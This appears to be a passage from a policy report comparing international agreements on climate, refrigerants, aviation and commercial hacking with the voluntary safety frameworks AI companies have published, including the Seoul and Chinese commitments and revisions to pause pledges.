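Learning can raise the countries' combined payoff more than a good bargain does. Suppose B discovers a cheaper method and its costs fall to A's level. Each country now chooses an effort of 1 out of self-interest and receives 1.5. Their combined payoff is 3, compared with about 2.81 under the reciprocal deal at the old costs, and neither has a reason to cheat. Cheaper solar panels had a similar effect on real climate policy.

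Tol (2016), in *The Structure of the Climate Debate*, points out that governments already provide peacekeepers and help in epidemics by pledging what they can and adding more if that is not enough. He calls the method messy and often inadequate but better than two decades of failed climate talks. He also thinks climate change is a fairly small problem that a modest carbon tax could solve, so he asks less of the method than most of its defenders do. Starting small and adding more later is riskier when the first failure could be irreversible.

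### When the lowest effort counts

In the worked example, A's effort helped even when B did little. In a weakest-link good, however, the party that does least determines the level of safety for everyone. A common example is a sea wall around a shared island, where water comes in at the lowest section no matter how high the rest is.

If the costs stay the same but each country gains 1 per unit of the lower effort instead of the total, B prefers an effort of 0.5 and A prefers 1. But if A makes an effort of 1 while B stays at 0.5, A gains 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of zero. A does best by matching B at 0.5, which gives A a net gain of 0.375 and B a net gain of 0.25.

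Distrust is now a greater danger than cheating, because a country that does less than its partner lowers its own safety too. If each country expects the other to make an effort of only 0.2, neither has a reason to do more, and both can get stuck there although they would prefer 0.5. Published, checkable pledges could help them coordinate on the higher level.

To get beyond 0.5, A has to help B. At a common effort of two-thirds, A's payoff rises by about 0.07 and B's falls by about 0.03, so A could pay B 0.05 and leave both better off. Giving the weaker party money or technology therefore improves A's safety more than setting a stricter target for A alone.

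Lighter duties for one country are harder to defend under these conditions, because everyone is then only as safe as those duties allow. Self-chosen targets have the same weakness, since a demanding pledge from one country cannot make up for a lax one from the other. The old argument over whether duties should be equal or tiered would become one over how high the common minimum should be and who should pay for it.

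### When caution costs the lead

In both examples so far, effort costs only money. In a race, a country that slows down to be careful may also lose its position to a rival. Suppose two countries, A and B, compete for a technological lead worth 10, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of taking the lead, so its expected gain is 5. If only one is fast, it takes the lead. Being careful costs 1, and each fast country creates a risk of disaster with an expected loss of 2 for each country. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

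| | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A careful** | 4, 4 | −3, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, −3 | 1, 1 |

Without the lead, both countries would be careful even with no agreement, because each would give up 1 to save itself 2. With the lead at stake, each gains 4 more by being fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose to be fast and end up with 1 each, when they would have had 4 each if both had been careful.

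Self-chosen pledges are much less useful in the race. In the climate example, A could raise its effort from 1 to 1.1 without any promise from B and lose only 0.005. In the race, a country that becomes careful alone loses 4. Even a reciprocal deal is fragile, since a country that cheats gains 4 and its partner loses 7. If the cheater's lead proves permanent, the partner may have no later round to retaliate in. A country would lose less by moving first if it could add precautions gradually without much delay, but this all-or-nothing game leaves out that option.

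The result also depends on how dangerous governments think haste is. A country would choose to be careful on its own if it expected to lose more than 6 from its own haste, because being careful loses it 5 in the race and another 1 in precautions. Shared evidence of danger could then make both countries careful, which a pledge cannot do. But both governments would have to believe the evidence. If only one did, it would slow down and the other would take the lead.

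### Which AI risks fit which form

Some AI risks are plausibly additive. Published safety research, wherever it comes from, adds to what every developer knows. Ordinary accidents with AI products, such as bad medical advice or lost data, also add up, and each country can reduce its share. Self-chosen pledges could help with these risks even if one country promised much less than the other.

Deliberate misuse is often closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the least protected model that is capable enough, especially if its developer has published the trained model for anyone to download. Strict safeguards in one country achieve little if a comparable model without them is available from the other. Similarly, a thief who wants a dangerous model can steal it from the developer with the weakest security.

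The risk that developers lose control of an advanced system lies somewhere between these two forms. Suppose, for illustration, that A's developers have a 1% chance of causing a worldwide disaster and B's have an independent 10% chance. The combined risk is 10.9%. If A halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 10.5%, but if B halves its risk, the total falls to about 6%. A's precautions still reduce the risk, but A would gain far more by helping B with its safety work.

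The race can occur with any of these risks because it depends on how much precautions slow a country down. Long tests before release, pauses in training and limits on computing power all take time or hold back capability, and a government that fears losing the lead will hesitate to promise them alone. Reporting accidents takes little time. Protecting models from theft may even help a country keep its lead, so its government has a selfish reason to promise it. A two-week safety test could suit a self-chosen pledge, while one that delays a model for a year would probably require a reciprocal deal that both governments could check.

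## Three other settlements: refrigerants, aviation and commercial hacking

Besides announcing self-chosen climate targets, Washington and Beijing took part in settlements on refrigerant gases, airline emissions and the theft of trade secrets between 2013 and 2016. None of the three used targets that each country chose for itself.

### Refrigerants: separate groups with dated schedules

Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace ozone-damaging chemicals that countries were phasing out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. But many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 to regulate them under the Protocol, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). China, India and Brazil objected that HFCs did not harm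 the ozone layer and belonged under the climate convention, where developing countries had no binding limits.

Obama and Xi removed much of this obstacle in June 2013 at the Sunnylands estate in California. They agreed to use the Montreal Protocol to phase down the production and consumption of HFCs, while countries would keep reporting their emissions under the climate convention. The understanding had no figures or dates. The choice of treaty mattered because the Montreal Protocol already had a fund to help developing countries pay for new equipment, and a workable definition of who qualified. According to Biniaz, a country had to be on an agreed list of developing countries and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the original ozone-depleting refrigerants, per person each year.

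In September 2016, the White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) recorded a more detailed joint position. The two countries agreed that developed countries should make an early first cut in HFCs and give developing countries more money, and that developing countries should freeze their use early. Six weeks later, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment after an all-night session in Rwanda. The table gives the main terms from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*. The limits apply to production and consumption, and each country's baseline includes a share of its older baseline for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the chemicals HFCs were replacing.

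| Group | Baseline | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most developed countries | Average HFCs in 2011–13, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Same years, plus 25% | None | 5% in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Average HFCs in 2020–22, plus 65% | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
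| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | Average HFCs in 2024–26, plus 65% | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

Negotiators had intended to have only two groups. According to Biniaz, they found that any schedule acceptable to every member of a group would have been too weak, so they kept the stricter schedules for most countries and gave some more time. The countries in the two slower groups identified themselves by saying they could not meet the normal dates, and the other parties agreed to later ones. Thirty-four countries with very hot climates can also claim a four-year exemption for some equipment if no suitable alternative exists. Kigali therefore let countries choose their own schedules to some extent, but only from those the others had approved.

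### Why China accepted a binding limit

The limit was generous at first. Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–22 and had an HCFC baseline of 60. Its ceiling would be 139 units, and even after the 10% cut of 2029 it could use 125, a quarter more than before. The extra allowance is there because companies that give up HCFCs often switch to HFCs. But the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, points out that the cap leaves China room to increase its emissions. China's national plan for 2025–30, reported by Dahe.cn (2025), includes no cut beyond the treaty's 10% by 2029.

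China had also been paid under this treaty before. In 2013 the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries cover the costs of conversion, agreed to provide up to $385 million for closing Chinese HCFC production. China makes about 70% of the world's HFCs, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Latest policy measures to tackle end-of-life recycling and disposal of cooling equipment*. Staying out would have been expensive for such an exporter, because from 2033 parties to the amendment may not trade in HFCs with countries outside it.

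The Senate approved the treaty in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, more than the required two-thirds, even though it gave China lighter duties, including a final deadline nine years later than the American one. American chemical companies sold substitutes for HFCs and wanted the treaty. It also set a schedule for China, which the Senate had demanded of developing countries in the Byrd–Hagel resolution and had not found in Kyoto. But senators still objected to classing China as a developing country, which was the basis for its later deadline. By 96 votes to none, they attached a declaration that China is not a developing country and told the secretary of state to seek a change in its status under the Protocol.

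### Compliance with Kigali so far

The Ozone Secretariat's draft tenth-anniversary review, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. All but one of the developed countries bound by the amendment met their first targets, and almost all developing countries in China's group met the 2024 freeze. Use in developing countries started falling after 2022, before any limit applied to them, which the secretariat calls a significant achievement. A less flattering explanation is that 2022 was the last year that counted toward the baseline for China's group, so until then a country that used more HFCs got a higher limit. India and the others in the last group have the same incentive until the end of 2026.

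The few violations mostly involve small amounts. Tajikistan used 8% more than its limit in 2023 and exceeded it again in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used nearly twice its limit in 2024 and offered to comply by 2035. The other parties found this unacceptable, and the country submitted a new plan to comply by 2027. Under the Paris Agreement, nobody could have required it to write a better plan.

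Other violations disappeared when officials rechecked the figures. EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with usable data were above their baselines. Zambia had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and its corrected figures were within the limit. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat* (2025) lists Nigeria's use as 24 million tonnes (in carbon dioxide equivalent) against a limit of 15.2 million, but the compliance committee had recommended raising the baseline to 25 million. Some of these corrections were surely justified, since many countries were collecting such data for the first time, but they also mean that part of the good record comes from higher limits rather than lower use.

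The treaty's parties can suspend trade with a country that breaks its rules. They first did so in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea after it repeatedly exceeded its limits for those chemicals. The practical effect was small because no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021.

Two problems could do more damage. One is that the emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making an HCFC, that governments report don't match atmospheric measurements, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, says the discrepancy was already contentious at the parties' 2025 meeting.

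Funding is the other problem. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The total is a little over half the panel's lowest estimate and well below the previous three-year budget, a record $965 million. By that November, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. If developing countries accepted binding limits partly because others would pay, the shortfall weakens the bargain just before the first cuts.

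### Aviation: one formula for competing airlines

The Paris Agreement's national plans do not normally cover international flights, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, deals with instead. The European Union tried to bring flights to and from its territory into its carbon market, but many other governments objected. In 2013 the United States brokered a compromise in which the EU suspended its rule for foreign flights and ICAO promised a global scheme by 2016. ICAO adopted that scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), nine days before the Kigali Amendment was adopted. CORSIA lets airlines increase their emissions past a baseline if they pay for reductions elsewhere.

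A few governments wanted to copy the Paris Agreement and let each country decide how much its airlines should offset, but most refused. Biniaz, who took part in American climate diplomacy at the time, gives two reasons. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international aviation law, forbids discrimination between countries' airlines, and governments feared for their own carriers' competitiveness. Chinese and American airlines, for example, compete on price for passengers flying from Shanghai to Los Angeles. If one government asked its carriers to offset half as much as the other did, they could charge less than their rivals on the same route.

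ICAO applied the offsetting requirement to routes. An airline owes offsets only for flights between two participating countries, and the same rule covers every airline on a route, wherever it is based. States could therefore join at different times without giving their own airlines an advantage over others on the same route.

They still had to agree on a formula, and fast-growing airlines wanted a different one from established airlines. In a hypothetical sector with two airlines, the established one emitted 90 units in the base year and still does, while the newer one has grown from 10 to 30. Together they must offset the 20-unit rise in total emissions. If each airline offsets its own growth, the newer one offsets all 20 units. If they split the rise in proportion to their current emissions, the established airline offsets 15 units and the newer one offsets 5.

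| Rule | Established airline offsets | Newer airline offsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own growth only | 0 | 20 |
| Share of the sector's growth | 15 | 5 |
| 2016 plan for 2033–35 (70% own growth) | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Revised plan for 2033–35 (15% own growth) | 12.75 | 7.25 |

The 2016 deal initially based each airline's obligations on the sector's growth and was to shift toward the airline's own growth from 2030. In 2022 the ICAO Assembly postponed the shift to 2033 and cut the weight of an airline's own growth to 15%, which favors newer airlines. Although the formula is the same for all airlines, it gives developing countries much of the relief that lighter duties would have given them. States kept a small degree of self-determination, since each could choose between two sets of emissions figures to put into the formula during the first three years.

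Competition explains only part of the outcome. Steelmakers also compete across borders, yet the Paris Agreement lets their governments set very different climate targets. But a steel plant's costs depend on many national policies, and an economy-wide target does not show how much steelmakers will pay. In aviation, the duty fell directly on the competing firms, and the Chicago Convention already prohibited discrimination. Governments are likely to resist self-chosen duties most where both conditions hold. AI meets the first condition, since a requirement to test models before release would fall directly on companies selling to many of the same customers. However, no equivalent of the Chicago Convention binds their governments.

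### Who would join the scheme first

Governments could not agree on which countries should go first. They considered using the volume of air traffic, but some wanted to combine it with a measure of development. Others opposed using national income per person because it might set a precedent for other negotiations. They then considered a list without criteria, so that each country could explain its place on it in its own way. That failed too, because nobody could discuss the list without draft names, and several countries disliked seeing their names on it.

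In the end, participation was voluntary until 2027. A state could withdraw at set intervals, but it had to follow the common formula while it took part. ICAO's staff would publish "information" on the volunteers, a word chosen to avoid creating another list. China wanted a reference to developed countries taking the lead, and the United States did not want a separate duty for them. They agreed to replace the Chinese principle with a factual statement that developed states "have already volunteered" and that several others had too.

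By 12 October 2016, 66 states with 86.5% of international aviation activity had volunteered for the pilot phase, which ran from 2021 to 2023. China and the United States had said in September that they expected to be early participants, but China did not follow through. In 2025 IATA, the airlines' trade association, still listed China, Brazil, India, Russia and Vietnam among the large aviation countries whose early entry would make a real difference. Only about 60% of international aviation emissions in 2021–23 came from routes between participants, partly because such countries were missing. China has kept its 2014 climate targets, which served its own plans, but joining the aviation scheme early would have cost its airlines money without much benefit at home.

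The number of participants has nevertheless grown each year, from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026* (2026). ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) put the number for 2027 at 134. From that year, participation is mandatory for any state whose airlines had more than 0.5% of world traffic in 2018, or that belongs to the group of largest states that together made up 90% of it. The least developed, small island and landlocked developing countries are exempt. India has decided to take part, as Aviation News Online's *India to participate in CORSIA from 2027* reports, and China is well above the threshold. IATA expects the scheme to cover at least 85% of emissions if the states that must join do so. ICAO cannot fine a state that doesn't, so the scheme will face its first hard test when airlines from reluctant countries have to buy credits.

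Measuring emissions has been the easier part. Airlines know how much fuel they burn, and states report the resulting carbon dioxide for each pair of countries. If a state does not report, ICAO uses its own estimate (ICAO 2025). GreenAir News found that 126 states had reported for 2024 and that ICAO had estimated figures for 12 more.

So far the scheme has required little of airlines. Because of the pandemic, ICAO used 2019 as the baseline for 2021–23, and emissions stayed below it, so airlines had nothing to offset. The baseline has since fallen to 85% of the 2019 level, and airlines now owe offsets. They can still meet this obligation entirely with credits, whose quality has long been disputed.

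### Commercial hacking: the same promise from both sides

On 25 September 2015, the day they issued their joint statement on the Paris talks, Obama and Xi also announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime cases, and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline. Within two months, G20 leaders had endorsed the same rule against commercial cyber theft.

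Both governments accepted the same duty, but each said it was already complying. American officials had long said that their agencies spied for national security and not for companies, while China denied stealing trade secrets. In practice, the United States expected a change only from China. Washington could therefore easily offer an equal rule, but it had no comparable activity of its own to resume if China cheated.

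The United States had put pressure on China before the promise. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as US Steel and Westinghouse, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions for such hacking. By late August newspapers were reporting that he might use it before Xi's visit, and Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

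Checking compliance with the hacking agreement was much harder than counting gas cylinders or fuel. A company may not notice an intrusion for months, and hackers route attacks through computers in other countries. The agreement also depended on intent. It did not ban ordinary espionage, including operations like the theft of about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China that summer. An intruder who copies the design of a jet engine could be working for an air force, an aircraft manufacturer or both, and the stolen files would be the same in each case.

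### Did the hacking stop?

The best-known measurement came from FireEye, an American security company, in June 2016. It studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests and found that their successful intrusions had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and was steepest in the summer before Xi's visit. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into corporate networks after the agreement. CrowdStrike, a competitor, had reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement, starting the day after it.

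The timing allows several explanations. The 2014 indictments and the threat of sanctions may have persuaded China's leaders that careless theft would do them more harm than good, in which case the agreement recorded a decision they were already making. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and prosecuting corruption, and both campaigns would have made it riskier for officers to hack companies for private profit. Some of the hacking may also have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so better concealment would have lowered its count even if the hacking continued. The fall was probably too large for concealment to explain all of it, but we cannot tell from the figures how much the promise itself contributed.

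American officials later concluded that the restraint had ended. Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, though he acknowledged that attacks had dropped sharply after it was reached. A month later prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens over a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said the thefts broke the 2015 promise. In July 2021 the United States charged three state security officers and a contractor with stealing research for Chinese companies and institutes. China denied the accusations each time, and the two countries had no shared body to which either could take the evidence.

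Neither government formally cancelled the agreement, and the two reaffirmed it in October 2017, when relations were still fairly good. By the time Joyce spoke, the two countries were in a trade war. The threat of further sanctions had lost much of its force because Washington was already imposing tariffs for several reasons.

### How the three arrangements compare

| | Who set the duty | Could others measure compliance? | Did it last? |
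| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigerants | All parties negotiated schedules for groups | Mostly, from production and trade data, with air samples as a check | Yes, though money is short |
| Aviation | ICAO's members agreed on one formula | Yes, from fuel use on each route | Yes, but China stayed out of the voluntary years |
| Commercial hacking | Two presidents made the same promise | Rarely, and intent hardly at all | The text did; American officials considered it broken by 2018 |

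The refrigerant and aviation agreements have lasted, while the hacking agreement, the only one of the three whose compliance could not be measured, broke down. Three cases can only suggest that measurement mattered, especially since the hacking agreement was also bilateral, had no permanent staff and offered China no money. Measurement and incentives also reinforced each other in the refrigerant treaty. The fund could pay for results because officials could count the gases, and countries had a reason to count them carefully because money and trade depended on the figures.

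Uniform wording did not determine how the burden fell in any of these cases. The airline formula favored fast-growing carriers, and the hacking promise required a change mainly from China. The Kigali Amendment, by contrast, openly gave China later deadlines, and both governments ratified it. Washington thus accepted tiered obligations and Beijing accepted binding ones, which counts against the view that neither ever will. They did so when each tier had deadlines and numerical targets, the final cuts were nearly the same, and China, which had more time, also received help to meet its targets.

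## Safety pledges that AI companies wrote for themselves

AI developers have written their own safety pledges since September 2023, when Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework. Such a framework states which AI capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In 2024 two governments persuaded much of the industry to make the same kind of pledge. These pledges are the closest equivalent in AI to the national climate plans, and by 2026 they had a record of participation, compliance and revision.

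### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included most of the leading American developers, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Four more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

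Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, explains how it chose them and gives examples of what would cross them. It also describes the safeguards that will keep its models below the thresholds. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory had to publish all this in a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

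The procedure is the same for every company, but each sets its own thresholds, much as countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement. The text contains no numbers, no list of dangerous capabilities and no common test. Companies are expected to take advice on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate".

The Seoul commitments are less demanding than the Paris Agreement in two ways. Countries are expected to make each new climate plan go further than the last, whereas the companies' approaches "may evolve" in either direction as long as they publish their reasons. The Seoul commitments also include no common review, and each company only has to explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess its models and its compliance.

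### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. The organizer was an industry alliance with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the industry ministry.

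Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the wording is identical. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the Chinese text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
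| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on risk | Each company sets thresholds and explains them | Each company sets "realistic" risk baselines |
| When a model exceeds the limit | No development or deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk | Nothing specified |
| Testing | Red-teaming for severe threats, by insiders and outsiders | Red-teaming before each release or update; reliability tests in fields such as health care, finance and law |
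| Publication | A safety framework and how the company carries it out | Safety measures and the model's abilities and limits, but no framework |
| Organization | Roles, responsibilities and resources | A safety team and a designated leader |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Openly released models | Not mentioned | Appropriate safety measures |
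| AI-generated images and sound | Ways for users to recognize them | Not mentioned |
| Research | Risks to society from frontier AI | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots |

The most important difference, shown in the second row, is that a Chinese signatory can set a baseline and then knowingly release a model that exceeds it without breaking any specific promise. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text goes further on data security and is the only one to deal with openly released models, an area where Chinese developers are especially strong.

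China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the Chinese pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence", partly because the word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The table partly supports this warning, since two of the six Chinese commitments concern data and infrastructure, which any software company has to protect. But the promises to red-team models and study uncontrollable behavior are also about AI safety in the Western sense.

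Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese commitments also had an organization that followed up on them. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organized their safety teams and which data they used in tests, and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. CAICT cannot enforce the pledge, but its ministry regulates the industry. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance helped form the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

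A revised version, which the Chinese security site Secrss reprinted in both languages, followed in July 2025. It adds a commitment to international cooperation and a provision for companies to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. But it drops the reference to "uncontrollable elements", which makes it weaker on loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Its absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because the new text was issued in the name of a research network whose founding members were universities, laboratories and think tanks.

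### Who published a framework

About a month after the deadline, ten of the original 16 signatories had published safety policies, counting a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organization that tests AI models. Magic, which signed later, had also published one. Many had waited for the deadline, as governments did with their climate plans in 2015. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the Paris AI summit.

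By December 2025, METR had since added only Nvidia to its list, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. The remaining six were Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories without a framework, including all three from China.

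The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has published conflicting records on Z.ai. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists a published framework for the company, but its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found no framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed in Seoul, so they had never promised one.

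Chinese developers could have followed a domestic example. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. A lack of expertise therefore does not explain why the companies have published nothing similar. Some may be taking precautions that they have not written into a public policy. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai was releasing its new model, GLM-5.3, in stages.

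A better explanation is that Chinese companies expect the state to decide what is too dangerous. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance, and one called this "complete passivity". This deference may be less of a problem for an agreement between governments. If the companies are waiting for instructions, a pledge from Beijing could change their behavior more than another company pledge would.

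### How outsiders have scored the companies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word, even though the Seoul commitments had called for thresholds whose breach people could assess.

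An earlier set of voluntary safety pledges, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024, allows a more direct test of compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had done to meet these pledges. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4% and the other ten averaged 40.7%, for an overall average of about 53%.

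The Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped its members. But its members also include the largest developers, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can afford safety teams and attract the most scrutiny. The difference in scores therefore does not show that joining the Forum made a company more careful.

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June. The experts graded nine companies in six areas, and each company's overall score is the average of its grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

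| Company | Signed in Seoul | Has a framework | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
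| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Whether a company signed in Seoul is a poor guide to its score. The best and worst companies both signed, and Z.ai, a signatory, scored about the same as Alibaba, which did not sign. Even publishing a framework does not guarantee that crossing a threshold will affect the decision to release a model. The reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected the two.

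The scores have weaknesses. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and they relied mainly on public information, which favors companies that publish a lot over those that report privately to a regulator. The index also counts whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline either. The differences between the middle companies are too small to mean much, but the gap between the top three and the bottom three is large.

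### The promise to stop

Companies have revised their frameworks several times, and in some respects the new versions go further. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, and Meta described possible threats in more detail. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line.

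Anthropic made the most prominent change to such a pledge. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

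Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The revised policy kept other duties, including regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others objected that if every developer may relax its rules when competitors do, all of them will end up with weaker rules. But in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' behavior.

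Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but it fails as a rule for the whole industry. If every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, nobody would have to pause in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions. If one developer were far ahead, only it would have to consider pausing, and its rivals could catch up while it paused.

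The revision is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. They let companies change their approach, but the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for competition. A company could get around that promise by redefining its thresholds, because the commitments allow it to consider "other relevant risk factors". For example, it might count only the danger its model adds to that already posed by competitors' models. Nobody has the authority to decide whether that would still honor the promise.

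By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. None offered to go first, or specified what would start or end a pause and who would decide. The companies had moved from a self-chosen duty to one that was reciprocal and uniform, and countries that are behind have tended to refuse uniform duties.

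### From promises to law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

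The external auditor could still be useful, because the Future of Life Institute had found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that some paid the outsiders who tested their models. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but such checks do not make the rules strict. The accord also covers only American companies and is too recent to have a record of compliance.

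California has gone further with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists a third state law, Illinois SB 315.

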